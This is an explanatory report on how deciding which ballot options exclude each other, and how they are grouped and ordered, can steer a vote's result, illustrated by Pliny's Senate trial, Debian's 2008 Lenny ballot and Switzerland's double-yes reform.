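# How deciding which ballot options exclude each other can steer the result of a vote

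## What is decided before anyone votes

A committee that votes on one proposal has little to arrange beforehand. Members vote for or against it, and if it fails, the status quo (whatever is already in force) continues. With a third option, somebody has to decide how to put the options to the vote, and that decision can settle the result. The decision may fall to a chair, a secretary, a rules committee, a parliament, a court or an electoral commission, and this report calls any of these a "procedural body". The procedural body sets the agenda, which is the set of options, how it groups them and the order in which people vote on them. Agenda control is the power to influence a result by setting the agenda, without changing voters' preferences.

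*Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) distinguishes an agenda's content, the list of options, from its structure, the rule for the order in which voters examine them. A procedural body can change either. The political scientist William Riker, quoted in the course slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, pointed out that people who don't control the procedure can still try to influence the result by misreporting what they want.

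Choosing a voting rule is fairly easy when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that always yields a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes a winning option lose because a voter came to like it more. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) sets out the proof. There is no comparably simple result for three options. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, is largely about this difference between two options and three. *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019) traces the subject back to a Roman senator who encountered the problem in the year 105.

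### The trial of Afranius Dexter's freedmen

The consul Afranius Dexter died violently on 24 June 105. *Pliny, Epistles 8.14* (Whitton 2010) takes this date from an inscribed chronicle found at Ostia. Nobody knew whether he killed himself, his household murdered him, or they killed him on his orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny the Younger describes three proposals in *To Aristo*, a letter to the jurist Titius Aristo. Pliny wanted to acquit the freedmen after their interrogation, a second senator wanted to banish them to an island, and a third wanted to execute them.

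Senators voted by gathering near the man whose proposal they supported. As the vote approached, the senators who favoured death and those who favoured banishment were sitting together, opposite those who favoured acquittal. Pliny objected and demanded a separate count for each of the three proposals.

Pliny gave several arguments against counting the votes for death and banishment together. Suppose, he wrote, that only three judges were hearing the case, one for death, one for banishment and one for acquittal. He saw no reason for the first two to be combined against the third, because banishment has no more in common with death than with acquittal. If anything, it is closer to acquittal, since both leave a man his life. Another senator had proposed banishing the freedmen and executing the slaves, and the Senate had made him split this into two motions. Pliny found it odd to divide one man's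 motion but combine the motions of two men who disagreed. He also cited the formula with which the consul ordered a division, which sent those who held an opinion to one side and those who held any other to the side of whoever shared it. A senator who wants an execution, Pliny argued, plainly holds an opinion "other" than banishment.

Pliny's opponents answered that the two severe parties should first stand together against acquittal and then settle the sentence between themselves. Pliny compared this to public games in which one fighter, chosen by lot, waits to face the winner of an earlier bout. He replied that once the Senate approves one proposal the others fall, so a proposal that does not enter the first count on equal terms never gets an equal chance later. The two sides disagreed about whether shared opposition counts as an opinion. Pliny held that senators who agreed only in opposing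 acquittal had agreed on nothing the Senate could carry out, while his opponents held that these senators had agreed on the most important point, that the freedmen should not go unpunished.

Pliny knew that separate counts might let acquittal prevail. He raised this objection himself and answered that senators should not use every available device to block the milder sentence. Grossi describes Pliny as presiding over the session, as does Vasić (2023) in *Did Pliny the Younger Attempt to Rig the Vote*. This fits the letter poorly, because Pliny recalls pressing his case despite frequent interruptions and mentions a consul showing senators where to stand. More likely, he argued from the floor and got his way by persuasion.

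### One set of preferences, two results

Pliny gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented. They describe a Senate of 100 members.

| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Acquittal | Banishment | Death |
| 35 | Banishment | Acquittal | Death |
| 25 | Death | Banishment | Acquittal |

Assume for now that everyone votes sincerely, following their true preference at each step. In Pliny's three-way count acquittal gets 40 votes, banishment 35 and death 25. Under plurality rule, where the option with most votes wins, the freedmen go free. (A majority requirement, under which an option must pass half of the votes, would leave all three proposals short.)

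If the Senate votes on guilt first, the 35 who favor banishment and the 25 who favor death together convict by 60 to 40. In the vote on the sentence, the 40 who wanted acquittal prefer banishment to death, so the freedmen are banished to an island by 75 to 25. No senator has changed his ranking of the three options.

Banishment beats acquittal 60 to 40 in a two-way vote and beats death 75 to 25. An option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. Grossi uses Pliny's case to show that plurality voting can select an option that a clear majority likes less than the Condorcet winner. Death has the least support and cannot win under either procedure, but removing it as a separate option changes the winner from acquittal to banishment, which then wins 60 to 40.

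Little of this depends on the invented numbers. Whitton supposes a split of 45 for acquittal, 25 for banishment and 30 for death, while Vasić assumes 40, 30 and 30, and banishment is the Condorcet winner either way. It wins whenever neither acquittal nor death has the support of half the Senate and nobody ranks banishment last. The senators who do not favour acquittal are then a majority, and they all prefer banishment to it. The same is true for death. McLean calls the assumption behind this single-peakedness, which means that the options lie along a line, here from mild to harsh, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The assumption is reasonable for criminal sentences, though Pliny does not record anyone's second choice.

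The Senate's normal procedure is also in some doubt. Grossi describes a vote on guilt followed by a vote on punishment as standard practice, and *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives the same account. According to Vasić, the Senate did not separate verdict from sentence. Pliny mentions no vote on guilt as such, only the plan to have the two severe parties stand together first. The arithmetic is the same under either description.

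### What the supporters of death did

After Pliny won the procedural argument, the senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and backed banishment. His supporters, left without a leader, did the same, so only two proposals remained. In the invented numbers, the 25 senators for death join the 35 for banishment, and banishment beats acquittal 60 to 40 in the count Pliny had designed.

This is strategic voting, which means voting to influence the final result even if that requires abandoning one's first choice. Pliny suggests that the man crossed either because he was convinced that Pliny's demand was fair or because he feared that separate counts would free the accused. The second motive is Pliny's guess about an opponent, but it explains the move better, since a man persuaded only that the counts should be separate could have stayed where he was and been counted there.

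Pliny never states plainly which proposal won, and readers have disagreed. One English version, in Roman Letters' *To Ariston*, has more senators for acquittal than for the other two proposals "put together", but acquittal would then have had an outright majority and crossing the floor would have been pointless. The Latin phrase, *in duabus singulis*, means that acquittal had more support than either of the others taken singly, and the Harvard Classics translation renders it that way. Whitton argues that banishment won, because the two severe parties together outnumbered the acquitters and because Pliny's closing words fit the order in which he had first listed the proposals. Whitton's conference proposal, *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, however, has Pliny securing an acquittal. McLean and Vasić both take banishment as the outcome, which is the reading that makes sense of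 the manoeuvre.

The letter entered modern theory through Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969). McLean describes how Farquharson used it as a running example to compare how senators would strategise when choosing between two alternatives at a time and among three at once. The method for two-way votes is to reason backwards from the last one. Horan's *Agendas in legislative decision-making* explains that nobody gains by voting against their own preference at the last vote, so everyone can predict which alternative will win. At the vote before it, people therefore decide by the outcome each answer will lead to, rather than by the wording of the question.

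Under the guilt-first procedure, everyone can foresee that banishment will beat death in the final vote. A vote for "guilty" is therefore a vote for banishment, and "guilty" wins 60 to 40, just as it did when senators voted sincerely. Pliny's three-way count has no later stage to reason back from, but senators can still work out how the others will vote. The acquitters gain nothing by abandoning acquittal, and the banishers have no reason to back death, the sentence they like least. The 25 who favor death can therefore see that it will lose whatever they do, so they choose banishment over acquittal. With strategic voters, both procedures give the same result, and Pliny's change of procedure would have freed the accused only if his opponents had voted sincerely.

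That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on senators knowing a great deal about each other. In the chamber, they could see who sat where and watch a leader cross the floor. Millions of people marking ballots in private cannot coordinate that way.

In a three-way count, voting sincerely means voting for one's favourite. In a vote between acquittal and "some punishment", it could mean two things for the 35 banishers. They might vote for the side that contains their favourite, and then the Senate convicts by 60 to 40. Or they might, just as sincerely, vote against the side that contains death, the sentence they most dislike, and then the Senate acquits by 75 to 25. *Agendas and Sincerity*, a contribution to a dispute over how to model agendas, makes the general point that some agendas allow more than one definition of a sincere vote.

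### When every option loses to another

Pliny's Senate had a Condorcet winner, but some groups have none. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cleo prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. Large groups can produce one too. If 101 voters hold each of the three rankings, each option loses to another by 202 votes to 101.

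If a chair now puts two options to the vote and sets the winner against the remaining one, the order determines which option wins. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, the final winner is A, and if C faces A first, it is B. With sincere voters, the option held back until last always wins. If all three voters reason backwards, the winner is instead whichever option beats the one held back. The chair can still get any of the three by choosing the order, so foresight does not help the group here as it helped the Senate.

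Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options solely by how voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such a rule must copy the ranking of one voter, a dictator. A group that refuses a dictator but keeps the first two conditions therefore has to let its ranking of two options depend on what voters think of a third option. Vannucci notes that Arrow defended the third condition mainly on the grounds that it guards against agenda manipulation.

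### Six decisions for whoever draws up the ballot

No rule can therefore make the procedural body's choices irrelevant. The body has about six choices to make, and Pliny's letter touches on all of them.

1. Which options exclude each other. Options are mutually exclusive if the group can adopt at most one of them, either because they cannot coexist or because the rules say so. Nobody can both execute a man and send him to live on an island, and Pliny built his case on that.

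2. How many options each voter may support. A senator could stand in only one place, which made the division a single-choice ballot.

3. Which options appear at all. The Senate's list shrank from three to two when one senator withdrew his motion.

4. What to bundle, that is, which separate proposals to put to the vote as one. The Senate unbundled the motion on the freedmen and the slaves.

5. How to group the options and in what order to take the votes, which the lawyer Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott analysed as successive divisions of the set of options. Acquittal against the two punishments was only one way to divide the three sentences. In the invented Senate, a first vote on life or death also ends in banishment. A first vote on banishment against everything else defeats banishment by 65 to 35, if senators side with their favourites, and acquittal then beats death.

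6. Which option prevails if several pass. In the Senate the approval of one proposal disposed of the rest, so the question did not arise. It does arise wherever voters may say yes to two rival texts, and the procedural body then needs a rule in place before the count.

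## Deciding whether two proposals exclude each other, and who decides

Most pairs of proposals are harder to classify than death and banishment were in Pliny's Senate. A town can usually have both a park and a library, and a parliament can usually pass two tax laws. If a ballot presents such proposals as rivals, someone has decided that only one may win, and voters may not realise that this was a decision.

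### Four grounds for calling options exclusive

Two proposals exclude each other most clearly when they are contradictory, for example if one sets a street's speed limit at 30 and the other sets it at 50. The law can also rule out having both, as when a city charter allows only one casino and two sites are competing for it. There may be enough money, land or staff for only one. Finally, the procedural body may simply announce that at most one option can pass.

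Anyone can check for a contradiction by comparing the two texts, and a lawyer can check for a legal bar by looking up the statute. A shortage of money is easier to create. Suppose a park costs 6 million, a library costs 5 million and the town council has set aside 10 million. The two exclude each other because together they exceed the budget by just 1 million, but the council chose that budget. It could find another million, plan a smaller park or open the library a year later.

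The procedural body has the most power when it can simply announce that two proposals exclude each other, because there is no text, statute or budget to check the announcement against. It can also choose which proposals to pair. A council that dislikes the library can pair it with whatever else the library's supporters want most, so that their votes split. For a long time, a rule of this kind stopped Swiss voters from approving both a citizens' initiative and the parliament's rival text.

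### Two practical tests

A procedural body can start by asking whether anyone could carry out both proposals, and should state the budget and period it is assuming. If no one could, the proposals are exclusive. If someone could, the body should ask whether a voter could coherently want both.

Two proposals can be compatible even though nobody wants both. For example, a town might have a budget gap of 2 million and a ballot offering a property tax and a parking charge, each of which would raise 2 million. All 100 voters want to close the gap, but half prefer the tax and half prefer the charge. If the town holds separate votes and people approve any measure that is better than leaving the gap open, both measures pass by 100 to 0, and the town raises 4 million although nobody wanted more than 2 million. The ballot should treat the two measures as rivals, because adopting one removes the reason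 for the other.

A body can also abuse this test, for example by arguing that a park and a library both serve the need for leisure, so one is enough. The best evidence against such a claim is a voter who wants both and can explain why.

It helps if the body publishes its tests, as long as it does this before it knows which proposals are coming and then gives its answers for each pair. An opponent can then point to a particular wrong answer. If the body picks its test afterwards, it can pick one that produces the grouping it already wanted.

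### A park and a library

Suppose 35 of 100 voters want both a park and a library, 25 want only the park, 25 want only the library and 15 want neither. If each person may choose only one option, the 35 who want both have to pick a favourite, and they split 18 to 17 for the park.

| Procedure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no votes | Park 60 to 40, library 60 to 40 | Both |
| One choice each, most votes wins | Park 43, library 42, neither 15 | Park |
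| One choice each, majority required | Park 43, library 42, neither 15 | Nothing |
| One choice each, "both" added, most votes wins | Both 35, park 25, library 25, neither 15 | Both |

Under the majority requirement, the smallest group gets its way, although 85 of the 100 voters want the town to build something. The 35 could get one of the buildings approved by coordinating, but at least 26 of them would have to choose the same one to give it 51 votes. The exact split of 18 to 17 matters only under plurality rule, where a single vote decides between the park and the library.

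Letting people rank the three options would help somewhat. The park and the library each beat "neither" by 60 to 40, so the town would get one of them. It still could not get both, because "both" is not on the ballot.

Separate votes also have a drawback, since they give the town two buildings when only 35 people wanted two. That problem belongs to the topic of voting on packages. But with separate votes, the town's voters can at least reach or reject that result themselves.

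### Massachusetts: the legislature may declare a conflict

Under Massachusetts's initiative procedure, a set number of citizens can petition to put a law or a constitutional amendment to a popular vote. Article 48 of the amendments to the state constitution, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Massachusetts Constitution*, allows the legislature to pass a resolution grouping two or more measures on the ballot as "conflicting" or "alternative", so that voters can adopt only one of them. The legislature also decides in the resolution whether each person may support every measure in the group or just one.

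The word "alternative" makes this a wide power. Conflicting measures presumably have to contradict each other in some way, but the article sets no condition for calling two measures alternatives. The legislature may also write its own substitute for a citizens' proposal, and the substitute then appears on the ballot as an alternative. A legislature could therefore write a competitor to an initiative it disliked, and the constitution would make the two exclusive.

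Suppose the park and the library were two grouped constitutional amendments with the support described above. If voters may support both, each gets 60 votes. Only the measure with the most yes votes takes effect, so one extra vote for the library would defeat the park. If voters may support only one, the counts fall to 43 and 42.

An initiative amendment needs yes votes from a majority of the people voting on it and from at least 30 per cent of everyone who casts a ballot. With 43 votes, the park loses by 43 to 57 if officials count the 42 people who chose the library as voting on the park, and wins by 43 to 15 if they do not. Article 48 does not specify which count to use, so if a legislature allows only one choice per voter, someone else has to decide how to calculate the majority.

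The article does limit the legislature in some ways. Members must take a recorded vote on the resolution. They may not group a constitutional amendment with an ordinary law, and they must leave voters a way to reject every measure in the group.

After the vote, courts have a separate role in deciding whether provisions of two approved measures conflict. If they do, the provisions of the measure with more yes votes govern. This does less damage than grouping, which discards the whole losing measure, including parts that could have worked alongside the winner. If two long measures conflict in only one clause, a court can resolve that conflict and leave the rest of both in force.

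Judicial review before the vote works best when judges have a written test to apply. Article 48 requires that the subjects of a petition be related or mutually dependent, and the state's highest court relied on that phrase in ruling that the attorney general should not have certified a petition intended for the 2018 ballot. But the article has no comparable phrase for challenging the legislature's decision to call two measures alternatives.

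### The European Parliament: amendments that fall

In a parliament, the question is often whether amendments to the same text exclude each other. The European Parliament's current rules (2025) cover the order of voting on amendments in Rule 190, split voting in Rule 192 and disputes on voting in Rule 200. Voting lists show how the Parliament's committees handle amendments that exclude each other.

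On 30 May 2022, the European Parliament's committees for budgets and for economic affairs voted on a report about the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The first item on the Parliament's results sheet, *BUDG-ECON First Voting Session* (2022), is a compromise amendment that replaced a subheading and the opening paragraphs. A note beside it listed what would "fall" if it passed: the original wording and fourteen other amendments or parts of amendments. The compromise passed by 86 to 9, so the rest fell without a separate vote.

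Treating amendments to the same sentence as mutually exclusive is easy to defend as drafting, since the final text can contain only one version, but the ideas behind them may be compatible. Suppose a draft tells a city to buy 10 buses. One amendment changes this to 20 buses and another to 10 electric buses. If a compromise of 15 buses passes and both amendments fall without a vote, nobody gets to vote on 15 electric buses. Whoever marked the second amendment as falling has decided that changing the number of buses rules out making them electric.

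The obvious safeguard is to allow an appeal to the members when someone rules that proposals exclude each other. *Policy Ballots*, a proposal for council voting from Accurate Democracy, would let a chair, parliamentarian or rules committee judge before the vote which combinations of amendments are incompatible. A majority could overrule that judgement.

An appeal would succeed in the park and library example if voters have separable preferences, meaning that what they want done about the library does not depend on what happens to the park. Under plurality rule, a ruling that the two are incompatible leads to the park alone, while separate votes lead to both. The 60 voters who want the library prefer both to the park alone, so they would win the appeal by 60 to 40.

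If an option needs a majority to win, the same ruling results in neither building being approved. The 35 who want both buildings support an appeal against the ruling, and the 15 who want neither oppose it. The appeal succeeds only if at least 16 of the other 50, who each want just one of the buildings, would rather have both than neither. Members must also be able to foresee the ruling's effects, which is plausible in a committee but much less so in a referendum.

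### Debian's vote on "Lenny"

Debian is a volunteer project that makes a free operating system. Its members, called developers, settle disputes by voting under a written constitution. The project's secretary runs the votes and also judges disputes about what the constitution means. In 2008 the secretary was Manoj Srivastava.

Debian's developers were preparing a new version, nicknamed Lenny. It included firmware, which is data that some hardware must load before it works. Manufacturers often distribute firmware without its source code. Debian had promised its users an entirely free system and had guidelines on what counted as free. The developers disagreed about whether to release Lenny with the firmware in it.

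Six Debian proposals ended up on one ballot, along with the default option, "further discussion". Voters ranked the options. A proposal survived only if it beat "further discussion" by a simple majority, or by three to one if the secretary judged that it overrode one of Debian's foundation documents. The surviving options were then compared in pairs. The figures come from Debian's *General Resolution* (2008).

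| Proposal | Majority needed | Ranked above / below "further discussion" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delay Lenny until it is free of known violations | Simple | 117 / 226 |
| 2. Release Lenny with proprietary firmware | 3 to 1 | 224 / 129 |
| 3. Release Lenny despite violations of the guidelines | 3 to 1 | 204 / 145 |
| 4. Let the release team decide about violations | 3 to 1 | 194 / 153 |
| 5. Release Lenny with firmware under a free licence | Simple | 191 / 160 |
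| 6. Stop requiring source code for firmware | 3 to 1 | 180 / 169 |

Debian could not both delay Lenny and release it. Proposals 2, 3 and 5 would each have released it under different conditions, and nobody needed more than one of them. The release team's powers and the policy on source code were separate questions, so Debian could have released Lenny with its firmware, trusted the release team with later cases and changed its source-code policy at the same time.

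### The objections and the secretary's defence

The dispute began a month before the vote, when Peter Palfrader (weasel, 2008) proposed the source-code resolution as a separate general resolution. Adeodato Simó (2008) objected to combining it with the vote process already under way, because Palfrader had not offered it as an amendment. Srivastava (2008) replied that all the proposals affected the release of Lenny, and that related proposals belonged on one ballot however they had been proposed.

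Voting opened on 14 December, and the complaints grew. Pierre Habouzit asked how he could vote for both proposals 2 and 4, since a win for one would defeat the other. Raphaël Hertzog (2008), in *Release Lenny GR*, called the vote the worst of his time in Debian. He ranked some options equally because they answered different questions and he had no reason to put one above another.

A developer who signed as Marga (2008) gave the fullest account of the alternative, which was to hold separate votes. She identified three questions: what to do about licensing problems in Lenny, whether the release team could decide which problems to ignore, and whether Debian should accept firmware without source code. A ranked ballot with one winner could answer only one of them. She thought separate votes were unlikely to produce awkward combinations of results, and she showed how to handle any that arose. For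 example, if developers voted to delay Lenny and also to accept firmware without source code, the firmware would no longer be a problem and only the remaining licensing faults would hold up the release.

On 17 December, Srivastava (2008) admitted in *Why the gr_lenny ballot is the way it is* that the ballot was "a mess" and that some of the proposals were compatible, but he defended it. He argued that every proposal would settle what to do about Lenny, and that only a proposal's proposer and sponsors had the right to withdraw it. Above all, he thought that splitting related proposals between ballots would invite strategic voting. In a reply to Russ Allbery, another developer, he said he believed some people were proposing separate ballots to game the system.

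His worry is serious when the proposals are true rivals, as in Ann, Ben and Cleo's majority cycle. Marga answered that this danger arises when competing options are on different ballots, and that each of her three ballots would be on a different question.

She had the stronger argument, but the issues were not completely separate. If Debian had stopped requiring source code for firmware, much of the quarrel over Lenny would have disappeared, so some developers might have voted on the general policy with only the coming release in mind. As a compromise, one ranked ballot could have held proposals 1, 2, 3 and 5, with separate ballots for the release team's powers and the source-code policy. That would have kept the competing proposals together and still let Habouzit vote for both the things he wanted.

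### The missing "both" option

Srivastava's other defence was that anyone could have proposed a combination. The project had discussed the idea in early November, and nobody had followed it up. Luk Claes (2008) found this unfair, because Srivastava had chosen to put everything on one ballot and now expected the people who disagreed to draft the missing options. Srivastava answered that he had not wanted to lengthen the ballot, and that developers would have called a longer one too complex. He also expected to be accused of abusing his power if he added options himself.

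Both men had a point, because the right to propose a combined option is a useful safeguard when there are two proposals, as the park and the library show, but becomes unwieldy as proposals multiply. Debian had four ways of dealing with Lenny, or five counting the choice to adopt none of them. Combining each of these with a yes or no on the release team and a yes or no on source code gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 entries. Three separate ballots would have let developers express much the same opinions with far less work.

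Software can help voters rank combinations of motions. In the scheme from Accurate Democracy, each voter scores the individual motions, a program uses the scores to rank the compatible combinations, and the voter corrects the ranking. Someone still has to tell the program which combinations are compatible.

### The secretary's own stake

Srivastava had proposed option 5 and seconded options 1 and 2. He had also decided which proposals needed a three-to-one majority, and he did not require one for options 1 and 5. Some developers suspected him of arranging the vote to suit himself. Jonathan Corbet (2008), in *Debian goes to the polls*, thought he had more likely acted in good faith, partly because options 1 and 5 would have had opposite effects. One would have delayed the release and the other would have allowed it, so someone rigging the vote would be unlikely to make both easier to pass.

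Allbery's list of "serious irregularities" in the ballot included the three-to-one requirement. Debian had released its previous version, Etch, after a vote that needed only a simple majority, and he asked what had changed. Srivastava pointed out that the Etch text was now on the ballot as option 5, again needing only a simple majority. Allbery checked and withdrew the complaint. He kept another, which is harder to answer. By requiring three to one, the secretary had assumed that releasing the firmware would override a foundation document, but developers disagreed about whether it would. Allbery suggested relying on the proposers' stated intent.

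The project's leader, Steve McIntyre, had asked Srivastava to delay the vote until he had dealt with its problems, and was unhappy that it went ahead. Srivastava resigned on 18 December. In his resignation message, which Russell Coker (2008) quotes, he accepted responsibility for the mistake and called the new arguments "fairly compelling". He also complained that people could have made them weeks earlier, when the proposals went up on the web or when he circulated a draft ballot.

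He had posted that draft on 10 December, four days before voting began. Coker explained that people with little time for Debian did not follow the mailing list for votes and noticed a dispute only when the ballot arrived. Publishing a draft is a weak safeguard if the people who would object do not read it. Some developers were preparing a petition to expel Srivastava from the project, an idea that McIntyre (2008) called "utterly absurd".

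### What decided the result

Voting continued until 27 December, and option 5 won. Bdale Garbee (2009), the acting secretary, announced in *Results of the Lenny release GR* that the release could go ahead with the firmware already in it.

The developers preferred option 2, the Condorcet winner, to option 5 by 171 to 105. Option 2 also beat "further discussion" by 224 to 129, or about 63 per cent. It needed a three-to-one majority, or 75 per cent, so it was eliminated. Option 5 won because it was the only option to clear its threshold. If every option had needed only a simple majority, option 2 would have won.

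The majority requirement therefore affected the outcome more than the single ballot did. Proposals 4 and 6 would probably have failed on separate ballots too if they still needed a three-to-one majority. For proposal 4 to pass, at least 67 of the 153 developers who ranked it below "further discussion" would have had to rank it above instead. Proposal 6 would have needed at least 82 of 169 to do the same. If a simple majority had been enough, separate ballots could have passed both proposals alongside option 2, because both beat "further discussion". In that case, the single ballot would have blocked two policies that had majority support.

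These figures come from a ballot that many developers resented, so they are an imperfect guide to how people would have voted on a different ballot. Hertzog, for example, ranked options with misleading titles below "further discussion" and considered ranking "further discussion" first.

### Changes to the rules

Steve Langasek (2008) wrote on 31 December that developers had no clear way to overrule the secretary's ballot, and no way to recall a secretary, without first amending the constitution. He was responding to a suggestion that a small group should take over interpreting the constitution. Langasek doubted that this would help, because he thought Srivastava had claimed a power the constitution never gave him, and dividing an official's powers does little to restrain one who exceeds them. He wanted developers to consider adding ways to overrule and recall a secretary, and above all to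 have a secretary they trusted.

Thirteen years later, Allbery proposed the largest revision of the procedure. Developers voted on it from 15 to 28 January 2022 (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2021) and adopted the version that set a maximum discussion period (Kurt Roeckx, *General Resolution*, 2022).

Under the old rules, the original proposer had special control over when voting began and could call a vote while others were still preparing rival options. The reform made the timing predictable and extended the discussion automatically if the ballot changed. It also treated all ballot options equally, which leaves less room for the argument Simó and Srivastava had about whether a text was an amendment or a separate resolution.

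Under the current Debian constitution, any developer with enough sponsors can add an option to the ballot, which makes it easier to add a missing "both" option. The developers can also appoint a new secretary if the leader and the secretary disagree, which makes it easier to replace a secretary who has lost the project's confidence. But developers who think two proposals belong on separate ballots still have to take the dispute to the secretary, who prepared the ballot.

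## Letting voters support one option or several

A town may be able to adopt only one of two new parking schemes, but a driver may prefer either to the present one. The procedural body has to decide whether the ballot lets her support both.

### Two reforms and the status quo

Suppose 100 voters are considering two schemes, A and B.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
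| 30 | A | B | Status quo |
| 30 | B | A | Status quo |
| 21 | Status quo | A | B |
| 19 | Status quo | B | A |

On a single-choice ballot, the status quo gets 40 votes and each scheme gets 30. The status quo wins under plurality rule because it has the most votes, and it also stays in place under a majority requirement because neither scheme has more than half. Yet 60 voters prefer both schemes to the status quo, so either scheme would beat it 60 to 40 in a two-way vote. This problem is called vote splitting, where supporters of change divide their votes between similar options and no option gets enough to win, although their combined votes would be enough.

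Now suppose voters can vote yes or no on A and B separately, and may approve both, a right called the double yes. Both schemes pass by 60 to 40. Since only one can take effect, all voters also answer a deciding question about which scheme they would want if both passed. A wins this question by 51 to 49, with support from the 30 voters whose favourite is A and the 21 status quo supporters who prefer it to B.

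As with the park and the library, the supporters of change could still win on the single-choice ballot by coordinating, but each camp would prefer that the other switch. For A to win, 11 of B's 30 supporters would have to switch under plurality rule, or 21 if a majority were required.

Opponents of A can also use the single-choice ballot to stop it. If A alone faces the status quo, it passes by 60 to 40. If opponents add B, which the same 60 people also like, those 60 votes split between A and B, and the status quo wins. This tactic works best with clones, which are options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other, as every voter here ranks A and B.

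### Switzerland's single yes

As in Massachusetts, citizens in Switzerland can propose a constitutional amendment through an initiative. Parliament may respond with a counter-proposal, its own text on the same subject. An amendment passes only if it wins a majority of the voters and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states.

The history of the voting rules comes from the *Message concernant une nouvelle réglementation de la procédure de vote* (1984), in which the Swiss Federal Council, the national government, asked parliament to change them. When Switzerland introduced these initiatives in 1891, its government wanted a two-stage vote. Voters would first choose between the initiative and the counter-proposal, then between the winner and the existing constitution. In the parking example, A would beat B by 51 to 49 and then beat the status quo by 60 to 40.

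Parliament did not want to call people to the polls twice. The upper house supported the government's plan, but the lower house prevailed, and Switzerland adopted a single-choice ballot. People could vote yes to the initiative, yes to the counter-proposal or no to both. Officials discarded any ballot with two yeses. The government had warned in 1891 that this system could produce results that did not reflect what voters wanted.

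On 13 March 1977, Swiss officials threw out 27,519 ballots in a vote with a counter-proposal, but only 2,245 and 2,382 in two ordinary votes on the same day. The Federal Council thought the ban on the double yes, a vote for both the initiative and the counter-proposal, explained at least some of the difference.

Blank answers caused a less visible problem, because an amendment needed more than half of all valid ballots. A person who answered the question on the initiative but left the question on the counter-proposal blank was in effect voting against the counter-proposal. In 1977, voters in St Gallen supported a counter-proposal by 56,808 to 50,932, but another 10,969 left the question blank, so the canton counted as rejecting it. Many people thought a blank was neutral, and two cantons made the same mistake when they counted a vote in 1982.

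### Four double rejections

By March 1984, the Swiss had voted 12 times on an initiative together with a counter-proposal. The counter-proposal won six times, the initiative won twice, and both failed four times. The table gives the yes votes in those four cases, with percentages calculated from the valid ballot totals in the government's annexes.

| Vote | Yes to initiative | Yes to counter-proposal | Yes to neither |
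|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants and consumers, 1955 | 392,588 (50.2%) | 317,934 (40.7%) | 9.1% |
| Health insurance, 1974 | 384,155 (26.7%) | 457,923 (31.8%) | 41.5% |
| Employees' say in companies, 1976 | 472,094 (32.4%) | 431,690 (29.6%) | 38.0% |
| Tenants, 1977 | 796,825 (42.2%) | 777,604 (41.2%) | 16.5% |

Nobody could vote yes twice, so the votes in the two yes columns came from different people. Each time, a majority of voters supported some change, but the constitution stayed as it was.

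That does not prove that vote splitting defeated a reform, because people who wanted one change may have disliked the other. A better test is how many supporters of the rival proposal would have had to vote yes to both. In 1977, the initiative would have won a majority of voters if about 19 per cent of the counter-proposal's supporters had approved it too, though it would also have needed many more cantons. The figure was about 60 per cent in 1976 and 73 per cent in 1974.

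The government noted that, on the arithmetic alone, the ban had probably defeated the initiatives of 1974, 1976 and 1977, but it criticised people who blamed the ban for all four double rejections. The arithmetical explanation is easy to believe for 1977, since both texts aimed to protect tenants and had almost equal support. It is less convincing for 1976, because the government itself acknowledged that the initiative's sponsors and the counter-proposal's supporters wanted different things.

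The 1955 vote is different because the initiative won a majority of voters and failed only because it carried just 7 of 22 cantons. The ban may have kept it from winning a majority of cantons too. In Schaffhausen it fell 104 votes short, while 3,890 people voted for the counter-proposal. If 15 per cent of the counter-proposal's supporters in Schaffhausen, Solothurn, Aargau, Glarus and Fribourg had also been able to approve the initiative, it would have carried 12 cantons and passed.

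Vote splitting is most dangerous when supporters of change are fairly evenly divided between an initiative and its counter-proposal. In 1982, an initiative on monitoring prices still won 56 per cent of valid ballots under the single-yes rule, because the counter-proposal attracted only 22 per cent.

Allowing voters only a single yes also affects what happens before a vote. Citizens' committees knew that two competing reforms might both fail, and by 1984 they had withdrawn ten initiatives in favour of counter-proposals, eight of which passed. The single yes gave parliament a bargaining advantage, because a committee that refused to withdraw its initiative risked getting nothing.

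### How the deciding question works

The solution came from a young economist, Christoph Haab, who published it in 1976. The canton of Basel-Landschaft adopted it and Uri followed in 1979. In 1984 the national government proposed a modified version for the whole country.

The government began by counting the opinions a person could consistently hold about an initiative, a counter-proposal and the status quo. There are 13:

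- six rankings without ties
- three that put one option above two equals
- three that put two equals above the remaining option
- complete indifference.

The single-yes ballot could record only four of these. A person who liked the initiative best and the counter-proposal second had to fill in the ballot the same way as someone who thought the counter-proposal was worse than the existing law. In the parking example, all 60 supporters of reform would have had this problem.

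The new ballot had three questions: whether the voter accepted the initiative, whether the voter accepted the counter-proposal, and which should take effect if the people and the cantons accepted both. Officials would work out the majority separately for each question and ignore blanks, so leaving a question blank would now mean having no opinion on it. Voters could therefore express all 13 opinions. For example, someone who liked the initiative but did not care whether the counter-proposal replaced the existing law could vote yes on the first question, leave the second blank and choose the initiative in the third.

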